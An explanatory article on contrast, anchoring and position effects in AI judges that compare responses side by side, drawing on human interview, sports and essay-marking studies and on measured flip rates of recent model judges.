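# Contrast and order effects when AI judges evaluate candidate responses side by side

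## How AI judges compare responses, and what counts as a bias

An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or ranks responses written by other models or by people. Developers use AI judges mainly when no program can check the answers and human raters would cost too much or take too long. A judge often reads several responses in a single prompt. Its verdict on one response can then shift depending on where that response appears, how good the responses around it are, or what score the judge has just given. Psychologists have described similar shifts, known as contrast and order effects, in people who rate faces, prices and works of art.

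According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge receives one or more responses, a criterion such as fluency or safety, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, and may add an explanation or advice on improving the text.

### Where the verdicts go

People first used AI judges to evaluate models. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) describes how two well-known benchmarks score models. MT-Bench averages the grades that a judge gives to a model's answers, and AlpacaEval calculates how often the judge prefers those answers to the answers of a fixed baseline model.

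Companies also use judges to produce preference labels, which record which of two responses is better. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times, with the responses randomly assigned as A or B. The company averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives a response a preference score.

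In reinforcement learning, a judge's verdict can directly become a reward. In the training Nvidia describes in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a judge compared each sampled response with the next, and the last with the first. For each comparison, it gave both responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and gave the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6.

A judge can also pick the best of several attempts before anyone sees an answer. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) tried this on competition mathematics in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*. The small open model Qwen3-1.7B solved 38% of the problems in the 2025 AIME contest with a single attempt. When the larger Qwen3-8B chose among several of the smaller model's attempts, the figure rose to 55%.

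### One question, three responses, four formats

Suppose a user asks why Earth has seasons, and the judge's instructions call for a correct answer that explains as much as possible in as few words as possible. Three responses come in:

- The short response: "Because Earth's axis is tilted."
- The full response: "Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year, which brings longer days and stronger sunlight."
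- The padded response: "Well, the reason we have seasons on this planet is basically that Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year."

All three responses are correct. The full response explains more than the padded one in fewer words. The short response is by far the briefest but explains the least, so its rank depends on how the judge weighs explanation against brevity. The table shows how the three might be judged in each of the four formats, using made-up scores out of ten.

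| Format | What the judge sees | What it returns | On the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The question, the criterion and one response | One score | Three separate prompts: short 6, full 9, padded 5 |
| Pairwise | The same, with two responses labelled A and B | A preference, at times with a degree or a score for each | Full beats short |
| Listwise | The same, with three or more responses in a numbered list | A ranking, the number of the best response, or a list of scores | Full, short, padded |
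| Batch scoring | Several items, with an instruction to grade each one | One score per item, written one after another | 6, 9, 5, if the items have no effect on each other |

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) write the pointwise format as r(x, y) → (t, s): from a question x and a response y, the judge produces a reasoning trace t and a score s. For the pairwise and listwise formats, they replace y with a set of k responses and s with a list of k scores, but keep a single reasoning trace. The judge therefore reasons about all the candidates in one text, and what it writes about one response is in its context when it scores the others.

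In the pairwise prompt for the Arena-Hard benchmark, which appears in *EnGRICH* (2026), the judge must first write its own answer to the question and compare both responses with it. The judge must then correct any mistakes, weigh helpfulness, relevance and concision, and choose from a graded scale that starts at "Assistant A is significantly better". In the listwise prompt of Toshniwal and colleagues, the judge analyses a numbered list of solutions and ends with the index of the best one. Their training prompts contained 2 to 16 candidates.

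Batch scoring is easy to confuse with listwise judging because the prompt may contain exactly the same responses, but the task is different. A listwise judge is told to compare the responses, whereas in batch scoring the items share a prompt only to save money and may even answer different questions. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, cite a text annotation study in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

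They also spell out why nothing in the model keeps the items apart. A language model writes its verdicts from left to right, so the probability of a whole set of verdicts y for the texts x is a product over the k slots of the batch:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Each factor depends on all the texts and on every verdict already written. By the time the judge grades the twelfth of 25 items, it has read the 24 others and produced eleven grades. The other items therefore influence the grade in two ways, which Xie and Alanwar call the text channel and the verdict channel.

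### The effects and their names

A *position effect* is a change in the verdict caused only by where a response appears in the prompt. For example, if a judge prefers the full response when it comes first and the short response when the order is reversed, the first position has won both times. *Primacy* is an advantage for what comes first, and *recency* is an advantage for what comes last. An *order swap* is judging the same pair twice with the positions exchanged, and a *flip* is a change in the preferred response after the swap. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use order swaps to measure consistency, the share of verdicts that do not flip.

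*Contrast* pushes a judgment away from a neighbouring item. The psychological study *Valuations of target items are drawn towards unavailable decoy items* gives the example of the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among larger circles; people also judge a face more attractive beside less attractive ones. In the seasons example, the short response would drop from 6 to 4 because it appears next to the full response.

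*Assimilation* is the opposite effect. It pulls a response's score towards its neighbour's, and would raise the short response from 6 to 7 beside the same neighbour. It is hard to predict which of the two effects will occur. *Sequential effects in preference decision* illustrates this with an artist whose picture hangs just after the most beloved work of the year. Visitors may find the picture poor by comparison, or they may carry their enthusiasm over to it.

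*Serial dependence* means that a verdict depends on the verdicts or items that came before it in the same session. The padded response might get a 5 when it is judged first and a 7 right after the judge gives the full one a 9. This example is assimilative, but a judge that becomes stricter after a high score also shows serial dependence. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* reports a human example from 2016, in which people called a face attractive more often when the face before it had been attractive. One explanation is that raters use the previous item as a reference point and adjust from there.

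*Anchoring* is similar, except that the point of reference is a score, a graded example or a fixed response placed in the prompt alongside the candidate. If the judge would have given the short response a 6, but gives it an 8 when the prompt mentions that an earlier grader gave it a 9, the earlier score has acted as an anchor.

The *decoy effect*, which economists call the attraction effect, needs three options. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), following 1982 work by Huber and colleagues, defines it as a reversal of the choice between two options after the addition of a third that is worse than one of them but not worse than the other. The padded response can be this third option because it is worse than the full response in both content and length but explains more than the short one. A judge would show a decoy effect if it preferred the short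 response to the full one in a pairwise prompt, then chose the full one when the padded response was added.

More than one of these names can apply to the same observation. When the short response scores two points lower after the full one, the cause may be its slot, the neighbour's text or the score of 9 that the judge has just written. Separating these causes requires experiments that change one thing at a time. Xie and Alanwar therefore describe an item's context by its slot, its set of neighbours and the neighbours' order, and redraw different combinations of the three.

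### When dependence on context is an error

Aggarwal and colleagues find that untrained judges perform substantially better when they compare responses, particularly on open-ended tasks. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) helps explain why. Two judges assessed descriptions of how a lander had performed, both by scoring each one alone and by comparing them, and comparison gave the more accurate order for both judges. The stronger judge used its scale badly, giving 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9. As a result, about half of the pairs that its scores should have separated were ties, compared with 2.7% for its rankings. But seeing other responses can also cause errors. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) scores several solutions in one sequence to improve reliability, and reports a failure mode that arose because each score was conditioned on the earlier solutions and their labels.

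A test for bias therefore needs to allow useful comparison. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) supply most of one in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They fix the criterion c and write y*(x, c) for the correct verdict on an input x. The judge's verdict must change when an edit to x changes y*, and stay the same when it doesn't. Whether an edit changes y* depends on the criterion, not on the size of the edit. For example, rewriting a claim in a more formal register doesn't change the correct verdict if the judge is checking whether the claim fits its evidence, but does if the judge is grading tone.

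Chen and colleagues apply this to edits of the judged text, but the reasoning carries over to edits of its surroundings. Context dependence is a bias when a change of order, an irrelevant rival or an old score alters a verdict that the stated criterion leaves unchanged. What this demands varies with the format:

- In pairwise judging, the preferred response must be the same after an order swap.
- In listwise judging, the short and full responses must keep their relative order when the padded one joins or leaves.
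- In batch scoring against a fixed standard, the score of an item must be the same in every context. Xie and Alanwar call a grader with this property *separable*.

Other changes are proper. If the instruction is to accept the best third of a batch, the short response may deserve acceptance among weak rivals and rejection among strong ones, because the criterion depends on the other responses. Li and Ding observe that people often submit items together so that each will be judged against the rest. The change is a problem when the user wants a fixed standard and the judge applies a relative one.

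Xie and Alanwar report a clear failure. A student wrote that an organism's "optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which a human grader marked correct. The model Qwen3-4B also marked it correct when grading it alone, with a probability of 0.97. In two random batches of 25, it marked the same answer partially correct, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85, and in a third batch it marked it correct again. The task was to grade each answer against a reference answer, so the other 24 answers in the batch should not have affected the grade.

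The test can show that two verdicts cannot both be right, but not which one is wrong. A judge that also reads the full response may notice an omission in the short one that it would otherwise have missed, in which case its side-by-side score is better. Xie and Alanwar found an example of comparison improving scores when they had four larger models grade the harmfulness of online comments. The batched grades matched human labels somewhat better than the grades given one at a time, because the models gave many comments the same grade when they saw them alone.

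A good judge needs a low flip rate, but a low flip rate proves little on its own, because a judge that declares every pair a tie never flips. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on scientific claims that they had edited either to overreach the evidence or merely to read differently. At settings where the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that altered what the claim asserted.

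### A wrong criterion and a distorted reading

Suppose a judge favors long answers and ranks a padded response above a full one in every order, whatever other responses are shown. Swapping the order won't reveal this fault. Li and Ding treat it as a question of *validity*, which is whether the judge's criterion tracks the quality people care about. They study *measurement*, which is whether the procedure recovers the judge's actual assessment. If a judge rates the full response higher but also favors whichever response is in slot A, its criterion is sound but the measurement is distorted.

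The words have a slightly different sense in the social sciences, where, as Chehbouni and colleagues explain, systematic errors reduce validity and random errors reduce reliability. A consistent preference for the response in slot A would therefore be a validity problem. Li and Ding's division is more practical for context effects because it separates faults that a different layout or a better statistical estimate can fix from faults that require a different criterion.

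Simple arithmetic from Xie and Alanwar shows that taking a majority vote over repeated judgments reduces the effect of random variation between batches but doesn't correct a consistent difference between batched and lone verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts the short response when grading it alone. If it also accepts the response in 70% of random batches, one batch contradicts the lone verdict 30% of the time, and a majority over many batches almost never does. If it accepts the response in only 30% of batches, one batch contradicts the lone verdict 70% of the time, and the majority nearly always does. In general, the chance that one batch contradicts the lone verdict is B + (1 − 2B)v. Here B, which voting doesn't change, is 1 if the usual batched verdict differs from the lone one and 0 if it does not, and v, which voting reduces, is the share of batches that depart from the usual batched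 verdict.

Calling a context effect a bias assumes that the judge has an underlying verdict for the context to distort, and researchers define that verdict differently. Xie and Alanwar use the judge's verdict on an item alone. Li and Ding estimate a fixed quality θ for each item from batched verdicts. In their model, the context adds a shift C, and a logistic function turns θ + C into the probability that the judge accepts the item. Every batch in their design contains the same items in a new order, so any effect of which other items are present becomes part of θ and can't be separated from the item's own quality. This doesn't matter for ranking those items against each other. For a pass mark that must mean the same thing in every batch, the verdict on an item alone is the safer reference, provided that the judge grades well without anything to compare.

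## Contrast, anchoring and order effects in human panels

A researcher can have an AI judge grade an item alone and then grade it again among others. Human interviewers can't repeat an assessment afresh, because they remember the candidates they have met. Studies of human panels therefore rely on schedules that put candidates in random order. If the order is random, a candidate's score shouldn't depend on their slot or on the neighbouring candidates, so a persistent correlation with either points to a bias.

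### Interviewers mark candidates down after a strong one

Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, analysed about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant. At each weekend workshop, an evaluator interviewed about twelve first-year students and rated each from 1 to 10, where 8 or more was a vote to admit. A fixed timetable matched randomly numbered candidates to evaluators and slots, so the interview order was random. Workshops had no quota, so admitting one student didn't take a place from the next.

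Radbruch and Schiprowski measured each candidate's quality as the average of two ratings from other evaluators, who had seen different people beforehand. They didn't use the evaluator's own score because the sequence might already have distorted it. They then estimated how a candidate's rating changed with the quality of each of the other candidates in the sequence, holding the rated candidate's own quality fixed.

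Candidates received lower ratings when the other candidates were better, and the quality of the candidate immediately before them had about three times the effect of the average other candidate's. When that candidate was one standard deviation better, the next one's rating fell about a quarter as much as it would have if their own quality had been one standard deviation lower. After a yes vote, the next candidate's chance of a yes was about 6 percentage points lower, against an average of 37%, a relative drop of 15%.

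In the 8,423 job interviews that Radbruch and Schiprowski studied at a consulting company, the drop was about 13 percentage points against an average of 31%, or 40% in relative terms. The interviewers all had professional training, but they saw only three candidates a day, and the effect is strongest early in a sequence. Among the grant evaluators, it shrank from about 10 points in the second and third interviews to about 3 in the last three.

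The effect persisted even though each candidate had three raters. An extra yes vote for one of the two people interviewed just before a grant candidate lowered that candidate's chance of a grant by 4.3 percentage points, against an average of 25%. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2021) estimated that if every evaluator had compared candidates with one objective norm, about 15% of candidates would have received a different rating and about 8% of evaluators would have put a different candidate first.

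Researchers have found similar patterns outside interviews. In a speed-dating experiment that Radbruch and Schiprowski summarize, men judged a partner less favorably after a more attractive one, though women didn't. When large firms announced good earnings surprises, companies reporting the next day had lower returns.

### Gymnasts, divers and essays

Sometimes a score moves towards its neighbour's. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, found this in gymnastics scores from the 2004 Olympics, where a high score tended to follow a high score. According to Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, the correlation between consecutive scores was 0.31 after controlling for the order of appearance. That control was necessary because coaches often save their best gymnast for last, so neighbours tend to be of similar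 ability and would get similar scores even from perfect judges. The control removes the effect of a steady rise in ability, but perhaps not the effect of every cluster of good or weak gymnasts.

Their experiments avoid this problem. According to Kramer, Jones and Sharma (2013), in *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, the experimenters changed only what judges believed about the gymnasts' nationalities. The scores showed assimilation when judges believed two gymnasts came from the same country, and contrast when they believed the two came from different countries.

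Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, expected assimilation among divers too, since the athletes dress alike, perform similar dives and try to move identically. The data covered eight finals from 2012 and 2016, each with eight pairs of divers and eleven judges. Across whole events, neighbouring scores correlated positively. But divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower, which makes neighbouring scores similar even if the previous dive has no effect on the judges. When Kramer analysed each round separately, the correlation was negative in six of the eight events, ranging from −0.19 to −0.36, and about zero in the two women's events of 2016.

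The diving result is weaker evidence of contrast than the interviews. Each correlation rests on only seven pairs of neighbouring scores. Even in a random order of eight scores, neighbours correlate at about −1/7, or −0.14, on average, because the best score can only have lower ones next to it. The teams also dive in the same order every round, so if the draw happens to alternate strong and weak teams, all eleven judges will show a negative correlation round after round, even if they judge fairly.

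In essay marking, the direction of the order effect seems to depend on the setting. Zhao and colleagues cite early experiments that found a contrast effect, in which college students gave mediocre essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. Their own data, from an English exam in China, showed the opposite pattern. There, 88 qualified raters marked 67,500 essays, randomly assigned by computer, on a 20-point scale where 16 or more counted as high. An essay scored 1.8 points more when all of the rater's previous nine scores had been high than when none had. When four of the nine had been high rather than one, a more common difference, the gain was about 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation.

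This is assimilation, and its strength varied greatly between raters. Seven of the 88 showed no clear effect, and the effect was weaker among experienced raters. Zhao and colleagues suspect that skilled people marking similar essays under pressure work half automatically and stop comparing carefully. A rater whose strictness drifts over five days of marking could produce much the same pattern, because drift also makes neighbouring scores similar.

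### Going last usually helps

A contestant's place in the running order can affect the result regardless of who performs just before or after them. In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) found that later contestants scored higher in the Eurovision Song Contest and in the World and European figure skating championships. According to newspaper figures quoted by Dean in *Important Eurovision research*, the first Eurovision act had a 6% chance of winning between 1957 and 2003, and the last had a 13% chance.

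Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, tested for order effects in New Wave, a contest for young pop singers that draws lots for the running order. Its judges hold up a card immediately after each song. Across 576 performances from 2005 to 2016, singing last rather than first was associated with a final rank about 19 points higher, on a scale from 0 (last place) to 100 (first place). The effect was no weaker on the second and third days, when the judges already knew the singers, and it remained when the researchers excluded everyone who sang first. However, position explained less than 4% of the variation in rank.

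Antipov and Pokryshevskaya found less of an order effect in the Eurovision finals of 2009 to 2012. Later songs did better with television viewers, but the same trend among the professional juries was weaker and could have been chance. Drawing the running order by lot doesn't rule out every other explanation. They point out that late performers can watch the early ones and may try harder as a result.

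Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that judges in the technical challenge of *The Great British Bake Off* favored the first dish they tasted and gave the last dish no advantage. The judges are experts who taste the dishes without knowing who made them, and the same pattern appeared in other English-speaking versions of the show. Tasting alone can't explain the difference from song contests, since *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options* reports a preference for the last drink in a long sequence.

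A fixed order can repeat the advantage in each round. Bindas, Kontek and colleagues (2025) note that classical music competitions with several rounds typically draw lots once and keep the order throughout, so the same musician may open every stage before the same jury.

### Numbers that carry no information

Even an irrelevant number can anchor a judgment, without another contestant for comparison. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the classic experiment, in which participants watched a wheel of fortune that the researchers had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65.

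Expertise doesn't remove anchoring. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll dice loaded to total 3 or 9. Those who rolled 3 proposed an average sentence of about five months, compared with about eight for those who rolled 9.

In both experiments, people's answers shifted towards the number. In a sequence, a high score just given may therefore raise the next score, while the excellent performance that earned it makes the next performance look worse. A study that records only the scores measures the net effect, which may be contrast, assimilation or zero.

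### Looking for likeness or for difference

Explanations differ on when an effect should appear. In *'Everything is relative'*, Mussweiler distinguishes two ways people compare a new performance with a standard. A judge who tests for similarity finds evidence of it and scores the performance closer to the standard, while a judge who tests for dissimilarity finds differences and scores it further away. The direction of the effect should therefore depend on which of the two the judge is looking for.

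In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, Haar (2004) asked participants to act as teachers and grade two exam performances in a row. The first was either good or bad, and an apparently unrelated task beforehand led participants to focus on similarities or on differences. Focusing on similarities made assimilation more likely, and focusing on differences made contrast more likely. Assimilation was the stronger effect across the three experiments. When participants could choose the exam questions themselves, they gave harder ones to students they expected to do well, so their expectations shaped the evidence they collected.

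The explanation is persuasive when researchers manipulate the focus in advance, but much less so when they infer it from the result. Kramer predicted assimilation because divers look alike. After finding contrast, he suggested that judging synchronization might make judges look for differences. The interview data are a harder problem for the theory, which implies less contrast between candidates who resemble each other. Radbruch and Schiprowski found more contrast when two successive candidates shared characteristics such as gender and field of study.

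### Holding back the extreme scores

Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, use *calibration* to mean the process by which a judge settles on a scale. A professor who gives the first student an A cannot give a higher grade if the second is much better. The professor can avoid this kind of inconsistency by staying near the middle until the range of performances is clear. Calibration therefore predicts that going early lowers good performers' scores and raises poor performers' scores, so early scores are closer together rather than uniformly low.

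In experiments with filmed oral exams, good performances received an A 11.5% of the time when judged fifth and never when judged first. Poor performances failed 30.6% of the time when judged fifth and 22.4% when judged first. Both university professors and students showed this pattern.

One experiment rules out comparison with earlier performances, which other theories could use to explain those results. Judges rated a single gymnastics routine as bad, average or good. Half expected to see only that routine, and half expected to see seven more. Of the judges who expected one routine, 57% chose "bad" or "good", compared with 25% of those who expected eight. No judge had seen an earlier routine, so only the expectation of later ones could account for the difference.

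Calibration may contribute to the late advantage in song contests, where most finalists are good. Bruine de Bruin offers another explanation in BioEd Online's *compete last finish first*, which is that judges look for what each new act has that the previous one lacked. Among strong performers, these new features are mostly good, so later acts gain. It is hard to separate the two explanations using data from finals, since both predict that good acts do better late.

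### Who comes to mind

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain contrast through memory. In their model, an evaluator compares a candidate with a norm made up of earlier candidates who come to mind:

V = q + σ(q − n)

Here q is the candidate's perceived quality, n is the norm, and σ is the attention the evaluator gives to the gap between them, which increases as the gap widens. The norm is a weighted average of earlier candidates' quality. Each earlier candidate's weight is their similarity to the present interview, in timing and personal characteristics, divided by the total similarity of all earlier candidates.

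Suppose two earlier candidates had qualities of 9 and 5, and the better one, who interviewed more recently, has three quarters of the weight. The norm is then 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8. With σ at 0.2, a candidate of quality 6 is valued at 6 + 0.2 × (6 − 8) = 5.6. If the two had interviewed in the opposite order, the weights would switch, and both the norm and the candidate's value would be 6.

Because the weights must add up to one, a memory loses influence when another fits the situation better. Radbruch and Schiprowski tested this by comparing candidates who had been interviewed equally long ago. Those the evaluator had seen last had more influence than those followed by one other interview. Relative similarity also mattered. A yes vote for the previous candidate lowered the next candidate's chance by about 8 points when the previous candidate was the more similar of the last two, and by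 about 2 points when the earlier one was more similar. The effect halved when an hour or more had passed and almost vanished overnight.

The same data are evidence against the explanation that evaluators were learning how good applicants usually are. The order of past candidates mattered a great deal, whereas an evaluator learning the usual standard would weight them all equally. Evaluators with experience of earlier workshops also showed as much contrast as newcomers, though they should have had less to learn.

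### The belief that luck must turn

The *gambler's fallacy* is the mistaken belief that a good draw makes a bad one more likely next. An evaluator who holds this belief would expect a weak candidate after a strong one, and that expectation might make the next candidate seem weaker. As Radbruch and Schiprowski report, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) examined more than a million decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and found that a positive decision made the next one less likely to be positive. They attributed this to the gambler's fallacy but did not rule out contrast as an alternative explanation.

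Both explanations predict alternating verdicts, so it takes finer detail to separate them. Radbruch and Schiprowski looked for differences in four places:

- Two yes votes in a row should make a third seem especially unlikely to someone who expects luck to turn. In the interviews, a second earlier yes added nothing to the effect of the last one.
- If evaluators only expected verdicts to alternate, the previous candidate's quality shouldn't matter once the vote on that candidate is known. It still did.
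- A general expectation of a weak candidate should lower every part of the score. At the consulting company, the previous candidate's analytical ability lowered the next analytical score almost three times as much as the previous candidate's social skills did. The corresponding difference for social skills was too small to be reliable.
- An expectation forms before the next candidate walks in, but the effect depended on how far apart the two candidates turned out to be.

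These results rule out the simple gambler's fallacy for interviewers. A version in which people hold separate expectations for each skill and type of candidate would fit more of the data, but Radbruch and Schiprowski found no version that explained relative similarity. Their tests don't show what happens in an asylum court, where a judge may decide hundreds of cases and has less reason to remember the last applicant's merits in detail.

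### What organizers have tried

Telling evaluators about contrast effects is easy, but it achieved little. For the second half of its 2022/23 season, the grant program expanded its briefing to explain these effects and ways to counteract them. Radbruch and Schiprowski detected no change in how one vote affected the next. They could rule out a reduction of half or more, but not a small one.

Judges could also withhold all scores until everyone has performed. Unkelbach and Memmert report early evidence that this stops examiners from avoiding extreme grades. But waiting doesn't remove other order effects. Eurovision scores rose with position whether judges marked each song at once or waited until the end, and order effects also appeared among the grant evaluators, who finalized their ratings only after their last interview. Bruine de Bruin suggests that even judges who score at the end form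 their impressions one performance at a time and carry them into their final scores.

Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015), in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*, tried settling the scale in advance. They start from a formula for where a performance S falls in its context:

R = (S − Sₘᵢₙ) / (Sₘₐₓ − Sₘᵢₙ)

A performance worth 7 is 0.83 of the way up a range from 2 to 8, but only 0.4 of the way up a range from 5 to 10. A judge who knows both ends of the range can place the first performance as confidently as the last. Fasold and colleagues had 57 handball coaches rate 20 videos of young players, in a new random order for each coach. Half of the coaches first watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test.

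As a group, coaches who rated dribbling without this preview gave the best or worst grade twice in their first 150 ratings and eight times in the remaining 150. With the preview, the counts were eleven and nine. In a gymnastics test, the preview raised the number of extreme grades in the first half from 5 to 15 out of 130. The study did not check whether the extreme grades were deserved. When Fasold and colleagues also counted the second-best and second-worst grades, the early avoidance disappeared in gymnastics. The preview also ties the scale to an earlier group, which may have been stronger or weaker than the one being rated.

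Organizers can also change the sequence. Drawing lots leaves the bias in place but gives everyone the same chance of a good slot, and Kramer recommends a new draw for each round of diving so that nobody follows the favorites in every round. Radbruch and Schiprowski estimated from simulations that timetables that keep similar candidates apart would weaken the link between successive votes by about 40%. Adding independent raters reduces the effect slowly, and both organizations would need about ten interviews per candidate, instead of three assessments, to halve the effect on final decisions.

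Judging each item outside its series is the closest human parallel to pointwise judging. Unkelbach and Memmert describe an experiment in which German football referees watched ten fouls, chosen so that experts would give a yellow card for about half. Referees who saw the fouls as the course of one match gave cards for 36.4% of them, while those who judged each foul on its own, in random order, gave cards for 47.3%.

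### Signatures to look for in AI judges

These effects may not have the same causes in a language model as in people, but each explanation of the human effects implies a test that works on any judge. Unlike an interviewer, an AI judge scoring a batch has already read the responses it has yet to grade, which affects how to interpret the results.

- Contrast: a response scores lower as the response before it gets better, with quality measured by separate judgments. If the human pattern carries over, the effect is strongest for the nearest and most similar neighbour and on the same criterion.
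- Assimilation or anchoring: changing only a displayed number, such as the previous score, moves the next score towards it while every text stays the same.
- A position effect: the same response gains or loses in a given slot, on average over many random sets of neighbours.
- Calibration: early grades cluster in the middle of the scale, and telling the judge to expect more responses makes its first grade less extreme.
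- The gambler's fallacy: a run of passes makes a fail more likely even when the quality of the earlier responses is held constant, and a longer run makes it likelier still.

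## First or second place in a pairwise comparison

A position effect is easiest to isolate when a judge sees only two responses, because swapping them changes only their order. The first reports date from 2023. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) recounts that Zheng and colleagues documented the effect in the paper that introduced MT-Bench, and that Wang and colleagues showed that candidate order could change model rankings.

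The judges of that period, including GPT-4, are now outdated. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) puts the flip rates in earlier work at 25% to 50%. Studies since 2025 report rates from 2% to 76%, depending on the judge and on how close the two responses are.

### Counting flips

To count flips, a researcher notes which response the judge prefers in the original order (c₁) and which it prefers after the swap (c₂). Over N pairs,

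flip rate = (number of pairs where c₁ ≠ c₂) / N

Studies that allow ties have to decide whether a win that becomes a tie counts as inconsistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) count it in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, where they call a pair inconsistent unless the second verdict is the exact mirror image of the first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan uses "flip rate" differently, for the share of repeated runs that depart from the majority verdict.

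Verdicts can also change because a model's output varies from run to run, so a study needs a control that repeats each pair in the same order. Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs for each of four small judges, and no verdict changed. Swapping the order of the same pairs changed 19 to 47 verdicts per judge. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model comparing statements for political science studies picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 identical repeats, but swapping the order changed its choice for almost 9% of pairs.

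A judge can be almost perfectly consistent when it repeats a comparison and still be influenced by the order of the responses. Norman and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench, but its verdict changed on 19% of the pairs when the two responses were swapped.

The flip rate doesn't show which slot benefits. Let f be the flip rate and g the share of flips in which the first slot won both times. If the judge never declares a tie, then

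first slot's share of wins = 1/2 + f(g − 1/2)

Suppose a judge changes its preference on 20% of pairs when the two responses swap places. If it always favors the first slot in those pairs, that slot gets 60% of its verdicts across both orders. If it favors each slot in half of them, the first slot gets 50%, and the judge looks unbiased on average even though order still decides a fifth of its comparisons.

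When researchers know which response is better, they can also report *consistent accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the better response in both orders. If a judge must choose and its choice flips when the order is swapped, it is right in exactly one of the two orders. Its accuracy averaged over both orders is therefore its consistent accuracy plus half its flip rate. For example, a judge that flips on 30% of pairs and is right on 80% of the rest has a consistent accuracy of 56% but an average accuracy of 71%, with the extra 15 points coming from pairs on which the order decided its choice.

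Shaik and colleagues found that when swapping the two responses changed a judge's verdict, the verdict in the original order was about as accurate as a guess. Their four judges agreed with the reference answer on 47–51% of these pairs, compared with 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same.

### Separating quality from slot

A graded verdict allows a finer measurement. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, used a scale from +2, a strong win for slot A, through 0 for a tie to −2, a strong win for slot B. They judged each candidate against a rival twice, first with the candidate in slot A (forward) and then with it in slot B (reverse). A preference for the candidate changes sign when the candidate moves, while a preference for a slot doesn't:

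forward = q + b
reverse = −q + b

Here q is the judge's preference for the candidate over its rival, and b is its bias towards slot A. Solving the two equations gives

q = (forward − reverse) / 2
b = (forward + reverse) / 2

Suppose the full response from the seasons example starts in slot A and the short one in slot B. If the judge's verdicts are +2 in this order and 0 in the reverse order, q and b both equal 1. The judge prefers the full response by one step and favors slot A by another. The slot bonus adds to the full response's lead in the forward order, but goes to the short response in the reverse order and cancels that lead.

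If the verdicts are +1 and then +1, q is 0 and b is 1. Slot A has won both times, and the judge has shown no preference between the responses. A flip rate that counts only changes of winner would include this case but not the previous one, even though the slot bias is the same in both.

This calculation assumes that a slot helps or hurts every response equally. It is also more informative as an average than for a single pair, because the judge answers in whole steps and a small position effect may not change its verdict. Gondara and colleagues therefore averaged over 500 candidates for each judge.

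### How often recent judges flip

Feng and colleagues measured inconsistency on 1,120 answer pairs. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, all small or inexpensive models.

They also built an easy and a hard test from the same 650 questions. For the easy test, six models of very different ability each answered every question. For the hard test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question, so the judge had to compare answers of similar quality, as it usually does in reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat on 14% and 44%. Some of this inconsistency is random variation, since the judges ran at their default settings, but that alone doesn't explain why the rates roughly tripled.

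Two studies from 2026 tested the same three stronger judges on very different material. Norman and colleagues used MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels mark which response is objectively correct. *LLMAdBench*, by Ai, Liu and colleagues, gave the judges two copies of an answer that differed almost only in where an advertisement appeared, and asked which copy was better overall. The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the order was swapped. In the *LLMAdBench* results, the first figure is for ads labeled "sponsored" and the second is for ads without that label.

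| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Ad placement | Slot A's share of wins, ad placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 24%, 27% | 42%, 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 28%, 33% | 37%, 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 13%, 23% | 49%, 49% |

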